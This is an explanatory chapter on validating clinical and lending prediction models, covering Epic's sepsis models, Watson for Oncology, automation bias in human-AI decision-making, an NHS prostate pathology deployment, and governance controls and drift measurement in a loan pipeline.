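The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first such order came before the patient met the criteria. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. This problem, called label leakage, makes a model look accurate even though the resulting alert gives the doctor no new information.

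The two lower AUROCs probably understate the model's performance somewhat, because a patient's result is the highest score so far, and a longer series of scores has more chances of containing a high one. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, or about 260 scores, while those with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours, or 15 scores. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used no doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 before patients met the criteria to 0.51 before treatment. Leakage therefore explains only part of the drop, and the rest comes from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early with little data.

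*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports external AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 for version 1. The lowest is the pre-treatment figure from Michigan. The highest matches a result from Cull and colleagues, who identified sepsis from billing codes, as Epic had. Most of the range may therefore come from differences in what the researchers chose to measure.

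### Epic's other tools

Other Epic tools besides the sepsis model also scored lower elsewhere. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected 22 external studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. They compared the results with Epic's own documents, which the company titles "Cognitive Computing Model Brief".

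| What the tool predicts | AUROC in Epic's documents | Pooled AUROC in external studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for deterioration held up well, and the gap for readmission is small. Part of the gap for deaths comes from which patients were studied, because it is harder to rank people by risk when all of them are seriously ill. Two of the three external studies included only people with cancer and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered older adults in general and found 0.82.

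A hospital should not plan around the pooled figures either. The sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across 11 sites, and Patel and colleagues warn that an average will not describe any one site. They also think poor results are less likely to be published, which would make even the pooled figures too high.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Version 2, released in 2022, adds up the results of many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis, at four American health systems that had just switched to version 2. All four systems had trained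 version 2 locally, and version 1 kept running silently on the same patients. To compare the systems, the researchers found the cut-off in each that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
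| Positive predictive value per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case that begins within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every health system. Epic's own AUROC figures for version 2 were 0.83 to 0.86, and this time they broadly held. They would still have been a poor basis for planning. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

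The 60% also leaves out some patients. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. In Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the sensitivity there was about 42%. An alert might not have helped these patients much, since they were already ill when they arrived, but a hospital that expects the model to detect sepsis on arrival should know that the 60% excludes them.

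Label leakage seems to be a smaller problem in version 2. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that the AUROC did not drop when they excluded scores after the first culture or antibiotic order, provided they used the definition of sepsis on which the model was trained. When they excluded scores after the first lactate order, however, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Their discussion reports no significant loss before clinical recognition, which is hard to reconcile with that fall.

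### Which patients, and which definition of sepsis?

Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 earlier encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and then ran it silently there. They applied three definitions of sepsis to the same scores from 198,494 encounters.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters that count as sepsis | AUROC |
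| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor could therefore report 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model, on the same patients, without making an error. A lender that buys a credit score has a similar problem, because "default" might mean one missed payment or three.

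The choice of patients mattered even more than the definition. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Including them raises a model's AUROC considerably because it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia, but doctors don't need help with that. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all encounters.

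Sepsis-3, in the form these studies use, also counts patients as healthy if nobody recognised their sepsis, because it requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. It may also date the onset too late. In the survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read eight real cases and chose to start antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. At MetroHealth, the typical correct alert came 4.2 hours before the patient met it. If the survey cases are typical, that alert came almost three hours later than clinicians would have wanted to begin treatment, though eight cases are too few to be sure.

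### Per patient or per prediction?

Most of these AUROCs count each patient once, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and staff may see many alerts. Tuttle and colleagues compared the two ways of counting at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital group near Boston. They ran version 2 in silent mode, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations, using the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

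To count results per patient, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for those who did not. The AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

For the count per prediction, they started two hours after admission. Every hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. By this count, the average AUROC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

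One reason for the difference is that half of the Tufts patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours. This left little time for a false alarm, which raises the model's score when each patient is counted once. The longer stays in the Michigan study of version 1 had the opposite effect. The per-prediction score at Tufts also leaves out the first two hours and compares patients only with others at the same stage of their stay, so it isn't raised by sepsis being most common soon after arrival.

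The drop at Tufts was unusually steep. With similar time windows, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs per prediction of 0.75 to 0.85, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84. Both teams had trained the model locally, which may explain some of the gap, but they also calculated the figure differently. Counting per patient suits a decision that staff make once, such as putting someone on a watch list, while counting per prediction is closer to the experience of a nurse who receives the alerts.

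Many hospitals reduce the number of alerts by muting the model for some hours after each one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. But at Tufts, the same eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC per prediction to 0.53, little better than chance. A false alarm can suppress a later, correct alert. The harm depends on what staff do after the first alert, because a nurse who then watches the patient more closely may not need the second.

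### Watson for Oncology

Most of the published evidence for IBM's Watson for Oncology measured whether the system agreed with local doctors, which takes less time than measuring patient outcomes. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, helped to train the system, which sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". In *An exploration of Cognitive Computing in Healthcare*, a master's project, Hossain (2015), an IBM employee, saw the system's potential to bring leading expertise to millions of patients.

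Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of Watson. Agreement with local doctors ranged from 23.2%, among 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea, to 95.8%, among 24 ovarian cancer patients in China. Many studies counted agreement even when Watson listed the doctors' treatment only "for consideration". In one study of 1,301 breast cancer patients, total agreement was 69.4%, but doctors chose a treatment that Watson recommended in only 25.1% of cases.

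Agreement can also change even if the system stays the same. After South Korea began to reimburse newer biological drugs, doctors prescribed them for advanced bowel cancer while Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy, and agreement fell from 64.2% to 20.3%. The fall exposed a real fault, but agreement would have stayed high if the doctors had been equally out of date.

As with the tender reviewers, agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose each case has one right treatment, doctors choose it 80% of the time, and Watson's recommendation matches theirs in 80% of cases. Watson could then be right in anything from 60% to 100% of cases, depending on how often it was right when they differed.

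In one of the studies that looked at survival, stomach cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. But doctors tend to depart from standard treatment when a patient is old, frail or very ill, and such patients die sooner regardless of the advice. To show a benefit, researchers would have had to compare similar patients treated with and without Watson.

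### How to validate a model locally

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently, without acting on its output, before using it, and to budget for a full local validation and for monitoring afterwards.

1. **Run the model silently.** It scores every patient, but staff do not see the scores, so alerts cannot change the treatment or the label. Mass General Brigham did this for five and a half months. If the hospital trains the model first, for which Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters, it must test on later patients.
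2. **Compare the scores with outcomes.** The hospital chooses its definition of sepsis beforehand, and clinicians read a sample of records to check that the definition finds the right patients. They should include some patients who never received antibiotics. Analysts then count only the scores from before doctors acted.
3. **Set the cut-off.** This depends on how many patients staff are willing to check to find one case.
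4. **Count the alerts per true case.** The count should include repeat alerts and apply any muting the hospital plans to use. Analysts should also count the sepsis cases that begin during a muted period.
5. **Recalibrate.** If 8% of the patients with scores between 20 and 30 develop sepsis, the screen should show 8%.
6. **Decide.** The hospital can reject the model, limit its use, or introduce it in stages with clinicians.

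The third step involves a trade-off that can be calculated. At a cut-off of 9, the model at Mass General Brigham would have flagged 212 of every 1,000 encounters, 24 with sepsis and 188 without. If a hospital is willing to check up to 20 patients to find one case, it accepts 19 false alerts for each true one, so each false alert cancels 1/19 of a true one. The net benefit is 24 − 188/19, or about 14 true alerts per 1,000 encounters. If the hospital will check only five patients per case, each false alert cancels 1/4 of a true one, and the net benefit is 24 − 188/4 = −23. By that standard, the hospital would be better off without the alert. The calculation assumes that every true alert is useful, so it overstates the benefit if doctors had already noticed some of the cases.

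Recalibration is necessary even for a model with a good AUROC. When Dutta and colleagues read the scores as percentages, the average gap between predicted and actual risk was 5 percentage points. Only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, so predicting zero risk for everyone would have had a smaller average gap. Recalibration can correct this without changing the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same and the old cut-off, converted to the new scale, flags the same people.

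The final decision has to rest on more than these measurements, because a model can predict sepsis well without helping anyone. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes a company spokesperson who pointed to published benefits for patients. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after an alert based on version 1 was introduced, but this was a before-and-after comparison that relied on billing codes. As Dutta and colleagues point out, staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if treatment doesn't improve.

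Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether version 2 saves lives, so a hospital that adopts it is assuming that earlier warnings will lead to better care. The hospital can choose which departments use it. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care, where staff already watch every patient closely.

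## Does a human decision-maker make the system safe?

At the lender, as in most hospitals, a person makes the final decision, and organisations often present this as their main safeguard. It protects people only if the person can tell good advice from bad. An officer who approves everything below the cut-off adds no protection. Assurance therefore has to cover the person and the system together. Their combined accuracy can't be calculated from the separate accuracy of the model and the officer, because it depends on what the officer does when the model's advice differs from their own judgement.

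### Measuring the pair

Researchers usually ask people to decide alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names four possible outcomes when the advice contradicts the first decision.

| | User switches | User keeps the first decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice right, first decision wrong | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
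| Advice wrong, first decision right | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Three useful rates follow from these outcomes:

- **Relative AI reliance:** correct switches ÷ all cases in which the advice was right and the first decision wrong.
- **Over-reliance rate:** harmful switches ÷ all cases in which the advice was wrong and the first decision right. *Explain To Decide* (2023) gives the formula for its complement, relative self-reliance.
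- **Override accuracy:** correct overrides ÷ all cases in which the final decision goes against the advice.

Suppose an officer reviews 100 past loan applications, each with a known right answer.

| First decision | Advice | Cases | Officer ends up following the advice | Final decision right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 | 6 |
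| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The officer alone is right in 72 cases and the model alone in 84. Together they are right in 78, more than the officer alone but fewer than the model alone. Relative AI reliance is 12/24, or 50%, and the over-reliance rate is 6/12, also 50%. The officer overrides the model 18 times and is right in 6 of them, so the override accuracy is 33%.

Each correct override adds one to the number of cases the model would have got right alone, and each wrong one subtracts one. With 6 correct overrides and 12 wrong ones, the officer and model together get 6 fewer cases right than the model alone. If the decision is yes or no, and the officer overrides the model only when she disagrees with it, the pair beats the model only when more than half of her overrides are right.

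This officer follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, so her choices about when to follow it are no better than chance. Persuading her to trust the model more would raise the score to 84 at most, which is what the model scores without her. To do better than the model alone, she has to tell its right corrections from its wrong ones. If she accepted 20 of the 24 right corrections and only 3 of the 12 wrong ones, the pair would be right in 89 cases.

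The lender's ordinary records can't provide these figures. They show how often officers override the recommendation, but not what the officers would have decided without it or whether refused applicants would have repaid. A questionnaire about trust can't provide them either. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people can trust a system highly without being able to recognise its mistakes.

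### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

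Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with clean advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was about 28 points if scores on the others stayed the same. At that rate, a tool that was wrong in 5% of cases would lower doctors' scores by about 1.4 points on average, compared with a tool that never erred.

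The trial had no group working without AI, which makes the 14 points hard to interpret. Some of the doctors given flawed advice may have done worse only because they lacked the help that the other group received, not because the errors misled them. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that also compared wrong suggestions with right ones. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

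A before-and-after design avoids this problem. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants interpreted images before and after seeing the AI's output. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points where the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 where it was wrong. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss 9.6.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The advice improved accuracy overall, but the experts abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong advice about 7% of the time. This was no more frequent under time limits, but the resulting errors were larger.

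For numerical estimates like these, researchers can calculate the weight of advice,

(F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. If an officer puts an applicant's risk at 10%, sees a score of 6% and settles on 8%, the weight is 0.5. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's, and its influence grew under time pressure.

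The rate of harm also depends on whether it is calculated from all readings or only those where the AI was wrong. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI misled readers into adopting a wrong diagnosis in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so it misled readers in 10% of the cases where it made a mistake. A hospital where the model makes more mistakes should base its planning on the 10% figure.

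Trials like these may exaggerate the problem in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that evidence of automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the studies that found the bias used online crowdworkers with no stake in the result. But trials may also understate the problem, because a doctor who knows she is in a study may check the advice more carefully than she would on a busy ward.

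### Ignoring good advice

Rejecting correct advice can do as much harm as accepting wrong advice. In the worked example, the officer got 12 cases wrong by rejecting correct advice and 6 by accepting wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, and others who lost trust in a system after an error even though it was performing as expected. Experts seem especially prone to rejecting advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which professional forecasters discounted an algorithm's advice more than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

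Resistance to advice can sometimes be useful. Equally good models can give the same person different scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment on college admissions in which these arbitrary differences hardly affected the experts' decisions. This protects applicants from the effects of an arbitrary choice of model. But if the scores influence the experts so little, they probably don't improve the decisions much either.

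People add most when they have information that the model lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they gathered and used "soft" information, such as what an officer might learn by asking a teaching assistant about her income in August. They added less when they distrusted algorithms, were mentally tired, or had interests that conflicted with the company's. Soft information was worth more when the company judged officers on the quality of their loans as well as the quantity.

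### Do explanations, warnings or training help?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The table gives ranges because the results depended on whether the accompanying explanation was also correct.

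| Advice | GPT-4 right | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice | Gain over working alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis without reasoning | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

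Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice the model's mistakes. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, since radiologists accepted wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with no reasoning. The step-by-step advice was also right more often. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format, but its advantage was not significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the pattern in the worked example occurs in practice.

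*Explain To Decide* describes another experiment with a similar result. Explanations affected how often people accepted right advice but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice. An explanation on the loan officer's screen may therefore persuade the officer to accept good advice more often without helping them catch bad advice.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the advice's accuracy, produced by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6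 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. It also probably overstates how well the traffic light would work on ChatGPT's own mistakes, because the researchers planted the errors in the trial. The three other models might share ChatGPT's mistakes and show green for them.

A system can also withhold advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a randomised study in which withholding advice reduced the harm from wrong predictions but led clinicians to miss more true cases. This trade-off may be more acceptable for a lender than for a cancer clinic.

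Effort also affects whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. If the lender requires a written justification for every override but none for an approval, it should expect officers to let more bad advice through. However, Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researcher urged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

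There is less evidence for training. All the doctors in both ChatGPT trials had taken a course on AI and were still vulnerable, but neither trial included untrained doctors for comparison. Raees and Papangelis counted how often various interventions improved appropriate reliance, and found seven positive results, five negative and six with no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies they reviewed tested novices, so even the positive results may not apply to loan officers or pathologists.

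### Articulate Pro

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes how three NHS hospital trusts, in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol, tested human decision-makers and an AI system together during routine work. The trusts introduced Paige Prostate, a commercial system that marks slides of prostate tissue as suspicious or not and grades any cancer it finds. The grades run from 1, the least aggressive, to 5, and help doctors choose between treating the cancer and monitoring it, which is called active surveillance.

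| Phase | What the pathologists did | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Baseline | Reported without AI | 564 |
| 2. Second-read pilot | Practised the procedure for phase 3 | 48 |
| 3. Second read | Locked their own report, then looked at the AI's output | 397 |
| 4. Concurrent read | Looked at the AI's output whenever they wished | 604 |

The study began in June 2022 and took about two years. It covered 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them with AI. The 11 pathologists were all specialists, and each trained on about 20 cases.

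In phase 3, a pathologist completed the diagnosis, including any extra stains or second opinions, and locked the report before opening the AI's output. If the output differed from the report on whether there was cancer, or on the highest grade, the pathologist had to order another test or consult a colleague before signing the final report. Differences between grades 4 and 5 did not count, because they rarely affect treatment. A local board of specialists then judged whether each change to a report could have affected the patient's care.

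Two of the three sites completed this phase, with 386 cases. The final report differed from the locked one in 21 cases (5.4%), and in 5 of these (1.3% of all cases) the difference could have affected care. For example, one patient whose tissue the pathologist had called benign turned out to have a low-grade cancer and went on to active surveillance. Another patient's cancer was regraded from 2 to 3, so doctors no longer offered surveillance, and he had surgery.

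Much of the benefit may have come from the second human opinion sought when the AI and the pathologist disagreed. Of the 21 changes, 19 were changes of grade, and the final grade matched the consulted colleague's in 18 of these but the AI's in only 9. In two cases, the AI proposed a higher grade than the pathologist and the final grade was lower than both.

Pathologists reviewed 158 of the 386 cases in this way, 16 of them voluntarily, which is seven or eight reviews for each changed report. Specialists often disagree about grades, so a second look at 158 random cases would have changed some reports too, but the study did not test this. No expert panel established the right answers, so the 5.4% measures only how often reports changed, and some of those changes may not have been improvements.

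Even a locked report can differ from what a pathologist would write without AI. In the low-grade cancer case, the pathologist saw the tiny suspicious area and considered ordering a stain, but expected the AI to flag it and called it benign for the time being. The AI did flag it, and the study counts this as a diagnosis that changed after AI assistance, though the pathologist would probably have ordered the stain without the AI.

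The third site completed only 11 cases in phase 3 because the data entry and compulsory reviews took too long, and it then went straight to phase 4. A lender that copies this design should allow enough time for the second-read phase, since it is the only phase that records a person's judgement before they see the advice.

In phase 4, one site completed its reports 30.1 hours faster on average than at baseline, while the other two showed no significant change. All three ordered extra stains in fewer cases (down from 39% to 24% at the site with faster reports), and the mix of diagnoses and grades did not shift significantly. Because the study compared different periods, other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to these results. Ordering fewer stains is an improvement if the pathologists were right to feel more certain, but the study did not check this independently, so a case counted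 as correct if the pathologist and the AI both missed a cancer.

Pathologists ranked the absence of a flag as the AI's most useful output, because it supported a benign diagnosis. In phase 3, however, the final report for 11 of the 54 unflagged cases was either cancer (2 cases) or a suspicious area that was not clearly cancer (9 cases), a category the model had not learned to identify separately. In phase 4, at the same two sites, this happened in only 2 of 90 unflagged cases. Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have looked harder in phase 3 because they knew a comparison was coming. If so, they looked less hard in phase 4, when the AI's output was available from the start, and Browning and colleagues rightly advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue.

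The safety claim in the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) is stronger than the data support. The study shows that specialists can work with the system without obvious disruption, but it did not track what happened to the patients.

### A safety case that depends on the pathologist

In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) analysed the same system at one of the three sites. Their team of clinical, AI and safety specialists mapped the workflow and asked what would happen if an output were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. They identified eight hazards: a false negative, a false positive, a marker pointing to benign tissue, three kinds of error in the map of suspicious areas, a disputed grade, and a late result. They listed causes and controls for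 each hazard and rated its probability and severity.

Some risks came from the hospital's own arrangements. For example, the hospital removed patients' identities before sending slides to Paige, so a result could have come back attached to the wrong patient. The hospital's IT specialists dealt with this by creating a unique link to each patient's results.

A misplaced marker can lead to a wrong diagnosis even when the system and the pathologist have each classified the slide correctly. In an earlier study, the system correctly classified a slide as cancerous but marked a benign spot on it. A pathologist who had already diagnosed cancer looked at the spot and changed the diagnosis to benign. The version in the NHS study also maps every suspicious area, and Jia and colleagues rate the severity of this hazard as negligible. They add that they would have to revise the rating if pathologists stopped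 searching the rest of the tissue.

For seven of the eight hazards, the controls include an instruction that pathologists make the final decision. But the team estimated only how often the system would err, not how often pathologists would notice, and they acknowledge that they could not fully evaluate how well pathologists and the system work together. The evidence for the lowest-level claims in the published argument also has yet to be developed. One control encourages independent judgement by hiding the AI's output until the pathologist clicks a button, but a pathologist can click it before forming an opinion. The locked reports from phase 3 could supply better evidence if an expert panel reread the cases in which pathologist and AI disagreed.

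### Does required oversight legitimise bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green objects to relying on human oversight at all. He argues that most research shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, which includes catching errors, correcting bias and making exceptions. He also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because officials feel safe adopting a flawed algorithm if somebody will review its output, and vendors and policymakers face less pressure to answer for the damage. The lender's board would make this mistake if it accepted a biased risk score on the grounds that an officer makes every decision.

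One reply is that oversight can work when people have useful information and a reason to think carefully. The two lending studies support this, as does a field experiment at a large European savings bank. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice from an AI and a human banker. The results went against the concern that bankers would make the advice worse by overriding the AI. Green's claim that people cannot provide reliable oversight therefore seems too general, though success in a bank is weak evidence that oversight would work in an overworked welfare office.

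Another reply is to give the overseer more power. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes matching the form of oversight to the risk. For bank loans, it recommends that an officer or risk manager make the final decision, consider circumstances such as a recent change of job, and be able to pause the system if it shows systematic bias. This answers the complaint that reviewers have no real authority, but not Green's main point, because an officer with full authority can still fail to notice that the advice is wrong.

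Removing the human may not solve the problem either. In the worked example, the model alone would be right in six more cases, but nobody would catch any of its 16 mistakes. The part of Green's argument that still holds is that anyone who cites human oversight as a safeguard must show that it works. The lender could test this by planting errors in the advice on 60 old applications and mixing those applications into officers' ordinary work. If the officers caught the errors in 45 of them, the catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The board could then decide whether a safeguard that may miss more than a third of such errors is good enough for these loans.

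## How do governance and control layers watch and restrain a system in use?

Loan officers will miss some bad advice, so the lender needs a control layer that works even when no officer notices a problem. The governance layer is the people and rules behind those controls. Someone has to choose the limits, take responsibility for each check and decide what happens after an alarm.

### One application, step by step

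Elena, a nurse who moved to Britain ten months ago, applies to the lender for £6,000.

| Step | What happens to her application | Owner | What the step can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Input checks | Her bank data show two salaries for March; a comparison with her payslip exposes the duplicate | Data engineering | Hold one application, or stop the pipeline if a whole feed fails |
| 2. Test for unfamiliar cases | Her credit file covers eight months, and hardly any past borrower had so short a file | Data science | Warn, or refer her to a person |
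| 3. Model | Version 4 estimates a 6.5% risk of default | Data science | Nothing alone, but the owner can roll back to version 3 |
| 4. Confidence limit | Five related models give estimates from 4% to 11%, on both sides of the 8% cut-off, so the pipeline abstains | Credit committee | Withhold the recommendation |
| 5. Policy rules | She is an adult, and repayments would take 31% of her pay | Credit policy | Block a loan |
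| 6. Referral | A senior officer reads her employment contract and approves the loan | Lending operations | Approve, refuse or ask for more |
| 7. Log | The pipeline stores the inputs, model version, flags, estimates and the officer's reason | Compliance | Support a later investigation |
| 8. Outcome | A year later, the lender knows whether she defaulted | Credit risk | Tighten the cut-off, roll back the model or stop the pipeline |

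A simple version of step 2 measures the distance between an applicant and the most similar past borrowers, and refers the applicant if that distance is greater than it was for 99% of past borrowers. For step 4, Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes "deep ensembles", which are several smaller models with the same design. If their predictions differ widely, there is less reason to be confident in the result. The lender needs both steps because all five models were trained on people whom earlier officers approved, so their predictions for someone unlike those people could be similar but all wrong.

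An article from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, sorts the possible responses to a request into three categories: allow it, constrain it, or stop or escalate it. Constraining a request means carrying it out in a reduced form. For instance, if the lender had a chatbot to explain refusals, the control layer might remove another customer's details from the retrieved documents before the chatbot wrote its answer.

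Referrals take a lot of staff time. If steps 1, 2 and 4 together send 15% of 200,000 applications a year to a person, and each takes 20 minutes, the lender needs 10,000 hours of work a year, or about six full-time officers. Stricter limits would send more of the errors to officers, who might then be too rushed to find them.

The first six steps also deal with one application at a time, so none of them can show that something has gone wrong with the system as a whole. An abstention on Elena's application is unremarkable, but if abstentions rise from 5% to 15% of applications in a week, something has changed. The lender will see that rise only if somebody counts abstentions across all applications.

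### Measuring drift

Drift in the data means that the applications arriving now differ from those on which the lender tested the model. Lenders often measure it with the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into bins, compare the share in each bin at launch (e, for expected) with the share now (a, for actual), and add up

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e).

The two factors always have the same sign, so no term is negative and changes in different bins cannot cancel out. Here is the calculation for the model's predicted risks.

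| Predicted risk | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 4% | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| 4% to just under 8% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 8% or more | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.063** |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little has changed and one above 0.25 means the population has shifted seriously, so the lender would take no action at 0.063. But the last bin, which contains the applicants the pipeline recommends refusing, has grown by half, adding 20,000 people over a year. The lender should set a separate limit on the share of refusals, because the index does not account for which bins matter.

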